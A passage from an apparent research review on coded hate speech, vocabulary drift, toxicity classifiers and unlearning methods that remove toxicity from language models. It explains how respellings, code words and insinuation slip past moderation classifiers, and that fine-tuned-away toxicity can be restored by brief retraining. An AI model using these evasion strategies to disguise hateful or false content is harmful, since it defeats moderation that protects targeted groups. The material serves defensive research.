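This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 1 towards 0. The number β is the amount of alteration at which half the readers lose the meaning, and α sets how steeply comprehension falls around that point. If β is 3 altered words and α is 1.5, then 95% of readers understand a message with one altered word, 50% understand it with three, and 5% understand it with five. Fillies and colleagues call the point at which most of the audience loses the meaning Majority Understandable Modulation. Readers who share more common ground can follow a more heavily altered message, so their β is higher.

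The other curve, D(d), gives the probability that a detector flags the message, which also falls as alteration increases. A writer who wants to reach as many people as possible will try to maximise the share of readers who understand, multiplied by the chance of escaping detection:

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

A writer's chance of evading the detector while still being understood depends on whether detection or reader comprehension falls first as more words are altered. Suppose both curves have a steepness of 1.5, with detection dropping to half at two altered words and comprehension at four. The writer's best choice is then three altered words, which 82% of readers understand and the detector misses 82% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a score of 67%. If the thresholds are swapped, so that comprehension falls before detection, three altered words is still the best choice, but the score is only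 about 3%.

### What happened to 700 altered sentences

Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. GPT-4o picked out the six words in each that contributed most to its being classed as misinformation. A researcher then altered the sentences step by step, starting with the most important words, until about half of each sentence had changed. The researcher used seven kinds of alteration, including respellings, abbreviations, emojis, paraphrases and code words, at five levels each, which produced 700 items.

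Seven language models then did two tasks. In the detection task, they judged whether each altered sentence contained misinformation. In the comprehension task, they tried to reconstruct the original words, and an answer counted as correct only if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

The detailed results are for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Half the sentences passed undetected when they contained an average of about 2.7 code words. But the model's success at reconstructing the original sentences fell to half at 0.85 code words, and with a single unfamiliar code word it recovered the original 40% of the time. On the fitted curves, almost no reconstructions are still correct at the point where half the sentences pass undetected. This resembles the second case above, in which the audience stops understanding the writer before the detector stops flagging the text.

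In all seven models, reconstruction of code words fell to half at between 0.5 and 1.2 altered words, before detection did at between 1.7 and 3.7. (The paper gives GPT-4o-mini's detection threshold as 2.7 in one place and 3.7 in another, but both are well above its reconstruction threshold.) Respelled words were different, because GPT-4o-mini could usually reconstruct them. When the spelling changes produced no new word, it still flagged more than 80% of the sentences at the highest level of alteration. Misspellings like those that got past a list of banned hashtags in 2012 are therefore much less effective against a language model.

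Detection declined significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and type of alteration, and reconstruction in 33. These results support the general trade-off fairly well for these models, though the support is weaker for comprehension. It is much less certain whether the trade-off holds for people reading hate speech.

The test used models in place of human readers. It probably understates comprehension, because the models had to recover nearly the exact word, whereas a person can understand a sentence without being able to say which word the writer replaced. The code words were also new to the models, which had no earlier messages to learn them from. The test therefore gives a fair picture of how a stranger handles a new code, but not of how forum members handle one they have used for months. Fillies and colleagues expect such members to tolerate more alteration, and their formula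 allows for this through β, but they didn't test it.

Altering words also affects misinformation and hate differently. A false claim about masks stops being a claim about masks once arbitrary words replace the important ones, so a model that no longer labels it misinformation may be correct. Hostility often remains after the group's name is replaced. If someone writes that thimbles are vermin and that the street should be rid of them, the sentence is menacing even to a reader who has never heard of the Velmari. The classifier that Magu and colleagues trained on Twitter relied on this remaining hostility. Hateful posts might therefore need more alteration than misinformation to evade a detector, or less if the detector relies on group names as heavily as the services in the 2025 audit did. Fillies and colleagues say that hate speech remains untested.

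### How far a hidden code can spread

In the model, the writer wants everyone to understand. That fits a propagandist on a large platform, but someone using a dog whistle wants part of the audience to miss the meaning, so only the in-group's comprehension curve matters. If the in-group already knows "thimble", using it in place of "Velmari" doesn't make the message harder for them to understand, and it may be enough to get past a classifier that relies on the word "Velmari". The trade-off between avoiding detection and being understood therefore hardly limits a small community whose members write for each other.

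It becomes a real limit when the community wants to recruit. A stranger who reads "Three more thimbles moved into our street" will think of sewing or be puzzled. Somebody has to explain the code, or use it often enough in revealing contexts that people can guess what it means. Moderators, journalists and researchers can read the same explanations. This is roughly what happened on Twitter in 2016, when Magu and colleagues were able to print a table of the code words, and at least one user in their data told a racist that people now knew what the words meant. A few people can keep a code hidden for a long time, but an arbitrary code word probably can't stay hidden for long once it is widely understood.

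However, a term that every regular user of a platform understands can still escape a classifier that nobody has updated. A widely known code has its best chance to spread between its public exposure and that update, and the length of this period depends on how quickly developers act.

Insinuation largely avoids the trade-off, because a remark like the one about bicycles contains no altered word to decode. The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues suggests that commercial services would often let such a remark through. Implicitly harmful remarks that rely on a familiar stereotype can therefore reach a large audience, unlike an arbitrary code word.

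The trade-off is mildly encouraging for developers who want to remove coded hate from a model. If a code stays within a small group, developers have few examples for a forget set, but the model also has little to learn from, provided that the group's posts are a small part of the training data. If the code spreads, developers and the model both have far more text to learn from, including articles and glossaries that expose it. Those explanations help developers find the hateful posts, but they also teach the model what the term means.

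## How harmful vocabulary changes over time

Harmful vocabulary changes partly because people try to avoid moderation, but also because they coin insults for new opponents, a crisis can make an old term more hurtful, and groups sometimes reclaim words used against them. A removal target describes harmful language on a particular date, and each of these changes makes it wrong in a different way.

### Four kinds of change

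The simplest change is a new word, such as "cuckservative". A forget set from before its invention cannot contain it.

An old word can also gain a new meaning. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which means ham and is now also a political insult. A model may be trained on thousands of recipes containing the word before it is trained on any text that uses it as an insult.

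A term's offensiveness can change while its meaning stays the same. Some terms for Asian people became more offensive during the COVID-19 pandemic. A developer who had left them out of a forget set because they seemed too mild would have to reconsider, even though the texts containing them had not changed.

Finally, the targets of a slur may reclaim it. Many gay and transgender people now call themselves "queer", which was long a term of abuse and can still be one when someone hostile uses it. Removing the word from a model could stop it from describing people as they describe themselves.

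Computer scientists call changes like these concept drift. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, define it as a difference between two times, t₀ and t₁, in how texts (X) and their correct labels (y) occur together:

p_t₀(X, y) ≠ p_t₁(X, y)

In real drift, the correct label for a text changes. "Three more thimbles moved into our street" was odd before the Velmari's enemies adopted the word, and is hostile now. In virtual drift, the correct labels stay the same but the texts being classified change, for instance because people are arguing about a new subject. Justen and colleagues also count a change in the proportion of abusive texts as virtual drift. A classifier's score can therefore fall even when nobody has invented or redefined a word, which matters for interpreting the evidence on ageing classifiers.

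### Why the innocent meaning survives

HALTT, the lexicon of 19 words that acquired a derogatory sense, covers the "gammon" type of change. Franzese and colleagues point out that standard research on changes of meaning often assumes that a new sense replaces the old one throughout the population. Hateful senses tend to develop in small, polarised communities. Their members start using "snowflake" as an insult while everyone else keeps using it literally, so the old sense need not disappear. Hostile speakers also benefit from keeping the old sense, because they can deny the insult only while the innocent meaning is in use.

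This explanation is convincing, but HALTT cannot show how common the pattern is, because the researchers included only words that fit it. They began with 21,263 entries from nine lists of offensive vocabulary. Basic checks, including whether Wiktionary had a usable entry, left 6,696. They then required each word to have at least one derogatory sense and at least one neutral one, and to appear at least four times both in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. These rules and some limits on very common words left 2,503. A small language model, given the definitions but not the words, confirmed the mixture of senses for 522.

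Next, two versions of Google's Gemini 3 picked out the hateful words twice, once in the role of an early twentieth-century linguist and once in that of a modern one. A word counted as shifted if a model judged it differently in the two roles. The selections from two runs of the same model typically overlapped by only about 20%, so the researchers pooled ten runs of each model, kept the 23 words that both models had selected at least once, and rejected four by hand. The instructions for the historical role listed "snowflake" as an inoffensive word, so its presence in the final 19 doesn't independently confirm that it shifted.

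Every word in HALTT moved from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since newspapers rarely printed slurs and no large archive of older hate speech exists for comparison. The lexicon was very unlikely to capture reclamation, and its entry rules excluded any insult that never had an innocent sense or had lost it. HALTT is useful for testing whether a method can remove one sense of a word and keep another, but 19 words out of 21,263 should not be treated as a rate.

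### From coinage to exposure

Coded terms are hardest to observe when they are new, because few people know the code. Unusually, outsiders noticed "Skype" and related code words on 4chan within months. Coded terms usually leave more evidence later, especially when politicians use them in public.

Mendelsohn and colleagues searched speeches in the US Congress from 1920 to 2020 for the racial dog whistles in their glossary. The share of speeches containing them began to rise in the civil rights era, after the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools in 1954. It kept rising until the 1990s and has fluctuated at a high level since. This agrees with the usual historical account, in which politicians turned to coded appeals once open racism became unacceptable.

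Mendelsohn and colleagues also scored each phrase by averaging the ideology scores of the members of Congress who used it, on a standard scale that ranks members from liberal to conservative by their votes. "Property rights" became increasingly associated with conservative speakers from the 1960s, but "welfare reform" only from the 1990s. They suggest that the phrases became dog whistles at different times.

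The evidence for that is thin. The search matched strings, so it also counted literal discussions of property law. A policy can also become a conservative cause without its name acquiring a coded meaning. Mendelsohn and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of what the glossary can do and make no new historical claims from it.

"Willie Horton" is a clearer case because outsiders exposed it publicly. In 1988, when the campaign advertisement about him ran, the members of Congress who mentioned Horton were on average extremely conservative. After critics called the advertisement racist, the average quickly moved in the liberal direction, presumably because the critics were now using his name too. Mendelsohn and colleagues conclude that the name no longer worked as a dog whistle, which fits the polling evidence that the advertisement lost some of its effect.

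The name remained in the record, though, and a developer who removed every passage mentioning Horton would also remove the criticism of the advertisement.

A coded term can keep working after its hidden meaning is exposed. Researchers had published experiments on the racial effect of "inner city" by 2007, but Paul Ryan's remark in 2014 still divided its audience. This is probably partly because "inner city" also has an everyday use, so speakers can still use it innocently or claim to. Horton's name, by contrast, had little use in politics apart from the advertisement.

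### Older tests of ageing classifiers

If harmful vocabulary drifts, a toxicity classifier that learned from old text should do worse on new text. Researchers usually measure this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

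A classifier's F1 score depends on how common hateful posts are. When they are rarer, a larger share of the posts it flags are false positives, as with the tweets about Skype, so its precision and F1 fall even if its error rates on hateful and non-hateful posts stay the same.

That is a problem for the best-known result in this area. In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) trained AlBERTo, an Italian language model, on about 11,000 tweets, mostly from 2015 and 2017, to recognise hatred of immigrants, Muslims and Roma. They then tested it on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Its F1 on hateful tweets fell from 0.557 to 0.330. Later papers, including those by Justen and Franzese and their colleagues, cite the experiment as evidence of rapid ageing.

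Over the same six months, however, the share of hateful tweets in the test samples fell from 32.5% to 8.6%. If AlBERTo had kept catching hateful tweets and wrongly flagging harmless ones at its September rates, this change alone would have reduced its F1 to about 0.32. Its recall rose from 0.54 to 0.71. The fall in F1 therefore doesn't show that AlBERTo had stopped recognising hateful language.

A better comparison in the same paper holds the test month fixed and varies the training data. On the February tweets, AlBERTo's macro F1 (the average of F1 on hateful tweets and F1 on the rest) was 0.587 after training on the old collection of 11,000 tweets and 0.679 after training on the preceding five months. Training on January alone, some 2,000 tweets, gave 0.673, so the small recent set worked better than the much larger old one.

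Even this is only partly due to vocabulary. Twitter's software had cut off the older tweets at 140 characters, and the model also learned from the recent ones how rare hate had become. Florio and colleagues estimate that training data should be at most six months older than the text the model will classify. That is reasonable advice for that monitoring project, but it isn't a measurement of how long hateful words stay in use.

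Justen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on reader comments submitted to a large German newspaper, using the moderators' decisions as labels. They trained one classifier only on comments posted before November 2019 and a second on the same number of comments spread over the whole period, including the test months. The second classifier's F1 score was about 0.04 higher in November 2019, almost the same in January 2020, and about 0.10 higher by June. The gap widened abruptly in March, when the pandemic began to dominate the discussion.

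The new words in these comments were mostly "Corona", "lockdown" and the names of virologists. The classifiers used a fixed list of 3,000 words and word pairs, so one trained on comments without "Corona" could not use the word. The experiment shows that an old classifier performs worse when the topic changes, but not that people had invented new ways to abuse each other.

In a further test, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into four-month blocks and ran each classifier on every block. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 on comments written after a classifier's training data, but barely fell on earlier comments. The researchers suggest that news coverage builds on old stories and so keeps their vocabulary. If hateful language accumulates in the same way, a removal target made from recent text would still cover much of the older language.

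### The yearly test in *Hatevolution*

Di Bonaventura and colleagues repeated the exercise with 20 models, including GPT-4o, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. All 20 models are now old, but the experiment is the broadest of its kind. The models labeled 3,000 Reddit posts as respectful or toxic, and the researchers scored the models' answers separately for each year from 2017 to 2022.

Most of the models got worse on hateful posts over the period and better on non-hateful ones. Even GPT-4o, which did best overall, saw its F1 on hateful posts fall from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that the models rely too much on old associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and miss newer ones.

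One of the weakest models points to a different explanation. FLAN-T5-small, a small open model, scored exactly zero on hateful posts in every year, apparently because it called everything respectful. Such a model has perfect recall on non-hateful posts, and its precision is simply *p*, the share of posts that are not hateful. Its F1 on non-hateful posts is then:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

FLAN-T5-small's score on non-hateful posts rose from 0.671 in 2017 to 0.828 in 2022, even though it labelled every post non-hateful in both years. The apparent improvement must therefore come from a change in the data, with the share of hateful posts falling from about 50% to 29%.

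The same change lowers GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts. If half the posts from 2017 were hateful, its two F1 scores for that year imply that it flagged 80% of the hateful posts and 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 posts, it would flag 400 of the 500 hateful ones and 150 of the 500 others, for a precision of 73% and an F1 of 0.76. At the same rates, but with the 2022 mix of 29% hateful posts, it would flag 232 of 290 hateful posts and 213 of 710 others. Its precision would drop to 52% and its F1 to 0.63.

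The last column of the table repeats this calculation for every year. It gives the F1 that GPT-4o would have had if only the share of hateful posts had changed.

| Year | Implied share of hateful posts | GPT-4o's actual F1 on hateful posts | F1 expected from the share alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2020 | 32% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
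| 2021 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The changing mix explains about 0.13 of the 0.16 fall. The rest comes from false alarms, because GPT-4o flagged about 36% of the non-hateful posts in 2022. It still caught about 81% of the hateful posts, and a model that failed to recognize new insults should have missed more of them.

The 2017 baseline is also unreliable. The scores for that year are consistent with a sample of only 120 posts, 60 of them non-hateful, and four more false alarms among those 60 would have raised the false-alarm rate to 37%. From 2018 onward, GPT-4o's recall fluctuated but fell overall from about 88% to 81%, so a small real decline is possible.

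The implied shares agree with the paper's data source, *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* (2023). Haber, Vidgen and colleagues labelled 945 of their 3,000 test comments (31.5%) as attacks. Most of the comments in their full collection date from 2020 or later.

A bigger problem with that source is that over 80% of the test comments are in Indonesian, because Haber and colleagues were studying the languages of Singapore and its neighbours and filtered out posts written only in English. The "English version" that Di Bonaventura and colleagues used appears to be a Google translation. Translation may well turn new Indonesian slang into standard English, which would hide the changes the experiment was meant to detect. In addition, most of the attacks are insults to individuals, and only 81 target a social group. The yearly test is therefore weak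 evidence of how models handle changes in hateful English, and would have been even if GPT-4o had done better.

### New words in familiar sentences

The second experiment in *Hatevolution* isolates new vocabulary more directly. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 pairs of sentences from an existing collection. The two sentences in each pair mean the same, but one contains a word or sense that became current between 2020 and 2023, such as "long covid", "doomscrolling" or "ice" for vehicles that run on petrol or diesel. Both sentences should therefore get the same label.

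Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o changed its label on 9.4% and Perspective on 2.9%. Some models never changed a label, but only because they gave every sentence the same one. New senses of old words, such as the one "thimble" acquired, caused slightly fewer label changes on average than new word forms did.

These results are better evidence than the yearly scores that unfamiliar words can disrupt a classifier. They don't show how much of the effect comes from novelty, because the researchers did not report what happens when another familiar word replaces the original. The new words were also mostly harmless, so the experiment mainly tests whether a word like "doomscrolling" interferes with how a model processes the rest of the sentence. With a new slur, the danger is that the model fails to recognize the one word that makes the sentence hateful.

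Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared the models' rankings in the two experiments with their rankings on four fixed tests of hate speech detection, including HateCheck and the Implicit Hate Corpus. The eight correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and they conclude that fixed tests are an unreliable guide to performance as language changes. But the comparison covered only 20 models, and all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. The data are also compatible with a moderate negative relationship or, for some of the pairs, a moderate positive one.

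The fixed tests did not agree well with each other either. Four of the six intervals for the correlations among them also include zero, so the correlations add little to the argument for keeping tests up to date. Developers still have good reason to update them, since a test from 2021 cannot contain a slur that emerged in 2025.

### How fast the vocabulary changes

Words for current events can spread within weeks. In the German newspaper comments, "Corona" appeared 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in the next two months. Political dog whistles can last for decades. Hateful slang on internet forums presumably changes faster than dog whistles, but none of these studies measured how fast. In the classifier experiments, classifiers performed worse after four to six months, but the decline reflects new topics and changes in the amount of hate as well as any new insults.

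HALTT cannot date the changes it reports, because its newspapers stop in 1964 and its online posts start in 2001. Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary misses codes that fell out of use before anybody exposed them, so it probably makes the typical code seem to last longer than it does. Nobody knows how many hateful terms appear each year or how long they usually stay hidden. Systems that search for new terms could eventually supply some dates.

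Until then, developers have no good basis for choosing how often to update a removal target. Yearly updates might be enough for "inner city" but far too infrequent for "thimble", and the delay between coining a term and removing it depends on many things besides the update schedule.

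## How removal methods define and erase their target

To update what a method removes, a developer needs new example texts for unlearning, newly labelled comments for removing a direction inside the model, or a new word list or classifier for filtering training data. The methods also differ in how much they erase.

### Gradient ascent on a forget set

In ordinary training, a model reads a text x and assigns a probability π(y | x) to its actual continuation y. The loss is −log π(y | x), a number near zero when the model expected the continuation and large when it did not. Each training step changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. Gradient ascent runs this procedure in reverse on the forget set, changing the weights to raise the loss. In other words, it minimises

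L = average of log π(y | x) over the forget set

The removal target enters this formula only through the texts in the forget set.

In *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), Yao, Xu and Liu tried gradient ascent on models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights. Their forget set contained harmful answers to questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset. After about 200 batches, the smallest model still gave harmful answers, although its loss on the forget set's answers had risen above 60. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful questions with blank space or nonsense, but it also answered a question about European languages with nonsense.

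At each step, their full method therefore raises the loss on harmful answers, trains the model to answer the same questions with unrelated text, and keeps its predictions on ordinary questions close to those of the original model. The share of the smallest model's answers that a classifier flagged as harmful fell from 47% to 6% on questions in the forget set, and from 53% to 7% on new ones. But the new questions and the classifier's training data came from the same dataset as the forget set, so the test doesn't show whether the method reduces other kinds of harmful language. Across the three models, the replies to harmful questions were mostly blank or nonsensical. Yao and colleagues accept this because they gave the models no examples of good answers.

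They also found that if the forget set contains questions and answers while the ordinary texts come from books, the model may learn to react to the format and ignore the content. A developer who paired hostile forum posts about thimbles with encyclopedia articles might end up with a model that breaks down on any forum post.

### A forget loss against a retain loss

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because log π keeps falling as π approaches zero. Training goes on pushing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), minimises

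L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

Here π₀ is the probability that the original model gave the text, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. For each text, NPO pushes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push by

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

When β is 1, W starts at 1. It drops to 0.18 once the model has become a tenth as likely to produce the text, and to 0.02 once it has become a hundredth as likely. As β approaches zero, W stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

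Developers usually add a retain loss, which is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. A toy model shows how the two losses can conflict. Suppose it looks only at the two preceding words. The forget set contains "Three more thimbles moved into our street", and the retain set contains "Pack three more thimbles in the sewing box". The model has one adjustable number for both sentences, the probability *p* that "thimbles" follows "three more", which starts at 0.30. With β at 1, the developer minimises

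2 log(1 + p/0.30) − α log p

The first term is the forget loss, which falls as *p* falls. The second is the retain loss, −log *p*, times a weight α, and it falls as *p* rises. Their sum is smallest when *p* = 0.30 × α/(2 − α).

| Weight on the retain loss (α) | Final probability of "thimbles" | Forget loss | Retain loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 2.30 |
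| 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 1.20 |

With α at 0.5, the model becomes a third as likely to produce the word, whether in the hostile post or the sewing instructions. With α at 1, neither probability changes. If the developer used gradient ascent instead of NPO, the sum would be (1 − α) log *p*, and any α below 1 would drive *p* to zero.

A real model reads the whole context, so it can lower one probability more than the other if it represents the two uses differently. The forget and retain losses also don't always conflict. Zhang and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B facts about 200 fictional writers and then made it forget some of them. Raising the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both the forgetting and the model's general ability, but raising it further to 5 made the forgetting worse. They suggest that the retain loss preserved the form of the answers while NPO removed the facts.

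When a model had to forget 10% of a set of invented authors, only NPO with a retain loss met the standard for forgetting while keeping most of the model's ability. That standard compares the treated model with one that never saw those authors, and such a model is easy to train when the authors are invented. Building the same comparison for contempt towards a group would first require finding all the contempt in a web-sized collection of text.

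### Scrambling the internal representations

Gradient ascent and NPO work on the probabilities a model assigns to words. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the numbers inside it. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write its loss as L = L_F + αL_R, where

L_F = average over forget texts of Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

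L_R = average over retain texts of Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

In these formulas, h(t) is the internal representation of token t at one layer, and h₀(t) is the original model's representation of it. The vector u points in a random direction, fixed before training, and c sets its length. The forget loss pulls the representation of every token in a forget text towards this scaled random vector, so later layers get no usable information. The retain loss keeps the representations of other texts close to the original model's.

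RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a project on dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. An early version of the method specified its target with keywords and a forget set of research papers and computer code. For each keyword, it compared the model's representations of two prompts, one calling the model a novice in the subject and the other an expert, then pushed its representations of the forget set in the novice direction. This cut one model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The paper warns that a poorly specified target deletes either too much or too little.

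The retain set was Wikipedia text. Texts closer to the dangerous subjects worked less well, because they could teach the model what it was supposed to forget. This suggests a problem for coded terms, since the texts that most need protection, such as sewing manuals and news about the Velmari, are also close to the forget set.

Researchers still treat RMU and NPO as standard methods, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) used both for comparison. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing representations regardless of the features they contain. A hostile post about thimbles may share many features with a sewing manual, and RMU's forget loss doesn't separate those features from the hostility.

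### Finding a direction for toxicity

A developer can also look for toxicity inside the model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) ran 561,808 online comments, each labeled toxic or non-toxic, through GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They averaged the last layer's representations of each comment and trained a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the averaged representation by a weight and adds up the results. It classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. Its weights form a direction, W, along which toxic and non-toxic comments differ.

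Within each layer, many small components add their own fixed vectors to the representation, in amounts that depend on the input. Lee and colleagues picked out the 128 whose vectors were most similar to W. To see whether W mattered, they subtracted it from the last layer's representation x while the model was writing:

x ← x − aW

The number *a* sets the strength. On 1,199 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, with a small loss of fluency.

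The words most closely associated with W were nearly all obscenities. Some of the individual components promoted milder words of contempt, such as "arrogant" and "shameful". All of these words are openly hostile, unlike the ordinary words in the remark about the Velmari and bicycles.

Subtracting W steers the model without changing its weights. Atil and colleagues built directions like this into an unlearning method.

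### Why toxicity needs its own objective

Atil and colleagues first tried to remove toxicity from four open models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, using an objective designed to remove dangerous knowledge. The forget set came from ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. They then tested the models on difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, and found that toxicity, as scored by a classifier, fell by only 2–3%.

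Their own objective uses a separate direction for each of nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. At each layer, they trained a probe on the original model's representation of a text's last token. They then trained the model to minimise

L_F = average over toxic texts of Σ (hᵢ · dᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the last token's representation at layer i and dᵢ is that layer's toxicity direction. The product is zero when the representation contains nothing along that direction. A retain loss again keeps the representations of ordinary text close to the original.

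This reduced toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model. To check whether it also made the models less capable, Atil and colleagues multiplied each model's freedom from toxicity (one minus its toxicity score) by its accuracy on MMLU, which they rescaled so that guessing counts as zero.

| Model | Untreated | RMU | Directions at nine layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
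| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

RMU improved none of the combined scores. The layer-by-layer method improved all four, but only Llama's gain was large. Atil and colleagues say that Mistral and Llama improved most, so Mistral's small gain in combined score suggests that it also lost some general knowledge.

The reductions of 2–3% and 6–24% are probably in percentage points rather than relative, though the paper doesn't specify. A relative cut of 24% could have raised Llama's combined score from 0.34 to 0.43 only if Llama answered about three-quarters of the MMLU questions correctly, which is more than usual for a model of its type.

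The probes suggest that one direction isn't enough because the direction changes between layers. Atil and colleagues compared Llama's directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Neighbouring layers had moderately similar directions, but most other pairs scored below 0.5, especially in the early layers. The late layers were more alike. In layer 11, the direction drew on a large share of the layer's numbers, so a developer could not remove it by switching off a few of them.

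A further experiment on Llama supports this. Changing one or two layers usually left toxicity near its original level, whereas changing three or more usually reduced it further. The choice of layers mattered almost as much as the number, and changing middle and late layers was especially useful. One possible reason is that later layers can rebuild a signal that training has suppressed in earlier ones.

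The experiment with different layers is stronger evidence than the comparison of directions, because probes for a harmless concept might also point in different directions at different layers, which Atil and colleagues didn't test. The training also didn't always work as the formula implies. In Qwen, the forget loss rose above 80 at some late layers, although the model still became less toxic. The labels used to train the probes and the classifier that graded the output both came from TRuST, a dataset that Atil and Passonneau had helped to create, so the improvement may be partly specific to TRuST's definition of toxicity.

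### What preference training leaves in place

Many developers reduce toxicity with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations, one preferred and one rejected. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium on toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompts, and its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a version of DPO that uses only the rejected continuations.

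However, the weights had hardly changed. The components that promoted toxic words were still there but were less active, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the model's representations away from the region that activated them. Lee and colleagues then restored the original level of toxicity with a small change inside the model. They conclude that DPO had taught the model to bypass its toxic components without removing them.

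Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this explanation incomplete. When they set the toxic components in four untreated models to their post-DPO activity levels, this reproduced only 2.5–24% of DPO's effect. The highest figure was for GPT-2 medium, the model Lee and colleagues had studied. The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the components of this kind. Roughly half of them moved the model towards toxicity, but the other half slightly outweighed them. Yang and colleagues agree that the harmful ability survives, but their result implies that a developer can't remove it by finding and deleting a short list of toxic components.

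More recent work has tried to erase the internal difference between toxic and harmless text. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, train a small classifier to tell from each token's representation whether it belongs to a toxic or a harmless continuation. At the same time, they train the language model to make that classifier fail. A retain loss keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original. Their method, REPO, reduced toxicity more than DPO, NPO or RMU did on RealToxicityPrompts:

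| Model | Untreated | RMU | NPO | DPO | REPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.363 | 0.230 | 0.224 | 0.206 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.486 | 0.356 | 0.439 | 0.244 | 0.215 |

REPO's advantage over DPO is modest here but larger after brief retraining on toxic examples. The retraining raised GPT-2's score to 0.357 when the model had been treated with DPO, and to 0.294 when it had been treated with REPO. REPO therefore seems to remove more than DPO does, though not everything.

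RMU also did much better in these tests than in those of Atil and colleagues, and on Gemma it beat NPO. These tests used smaller models, different forget texts and different graders, so it is hard to say which change explains the better results. Atil and colleagues have good evidence that toxicity needs its own objective in the four models they tested, but it doesn't show that RMU always fails on toxicity.

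### Suppressing toxic text during training

A developer who still controls the original training can intervene earlier by filtering the data with a list of banned words or a toxicity classifier. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) compared both filters with a method that looks for the training text responsible for a model's toxicity.

IF-Guide begins with toxic and harmless reference texts. For each token in the training data, it estimates how much learning that token would make the toxic references more likely, compared with the harmless ones. The influence score is

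S = (g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ d

The vector g_toxic is the change in the weights that would most quickly make the toxic references more likely, and g_safe is the equivalent for the harmless ones. The vector d is the change that learning the token would push the weights towards, and H⁻¹ adjusts for how sensitive the training loss is to different changes in the weights. A high score means that learning the token would move the model towards toxic text.

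IF-Guide picks out tokens in the top 1% of scores, starting with the documents that contain the most of them, and includes the token on either side. It stops when it has selected 2% of the training data. The model then trains with the loss

L = −Σ log π(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log π(selected tokens)

The first sum is ordinary training. The second is gradient ascent on the selected tokens, and λ sets its strength. The model therefore learns to avoid those tokens in context while it learns everything else.

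Coalson and colleagues trained several small models from scratch and had each write 25 continuations of every test prompt. The table gives the highest toxicity score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts, for a model with a billion weights. It also gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Training | Highest toxicity score | Perplexity |
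|---|---:|---:|
| No protection | 0.585 | 18.7 |
| Word filter | 0.458 | 18.5 |
| Classifier filter | 0.375 | 18.6 |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 22.2 |

The filters barely reduced fluency but left much of the toxicity, perhaps because the models still learned from toxic text the filters missed. IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more, but with a noticeable loss of fluency. The experiment used the Detoxify classifier to select the toxic references, run the classifier filter and score all the results. It therefore shows that IF-Guide is good at reducing what Detoxify classifies as toxic, but a coded post about thimbles that Detoxify classifies as harmless would not be among the toxic references.

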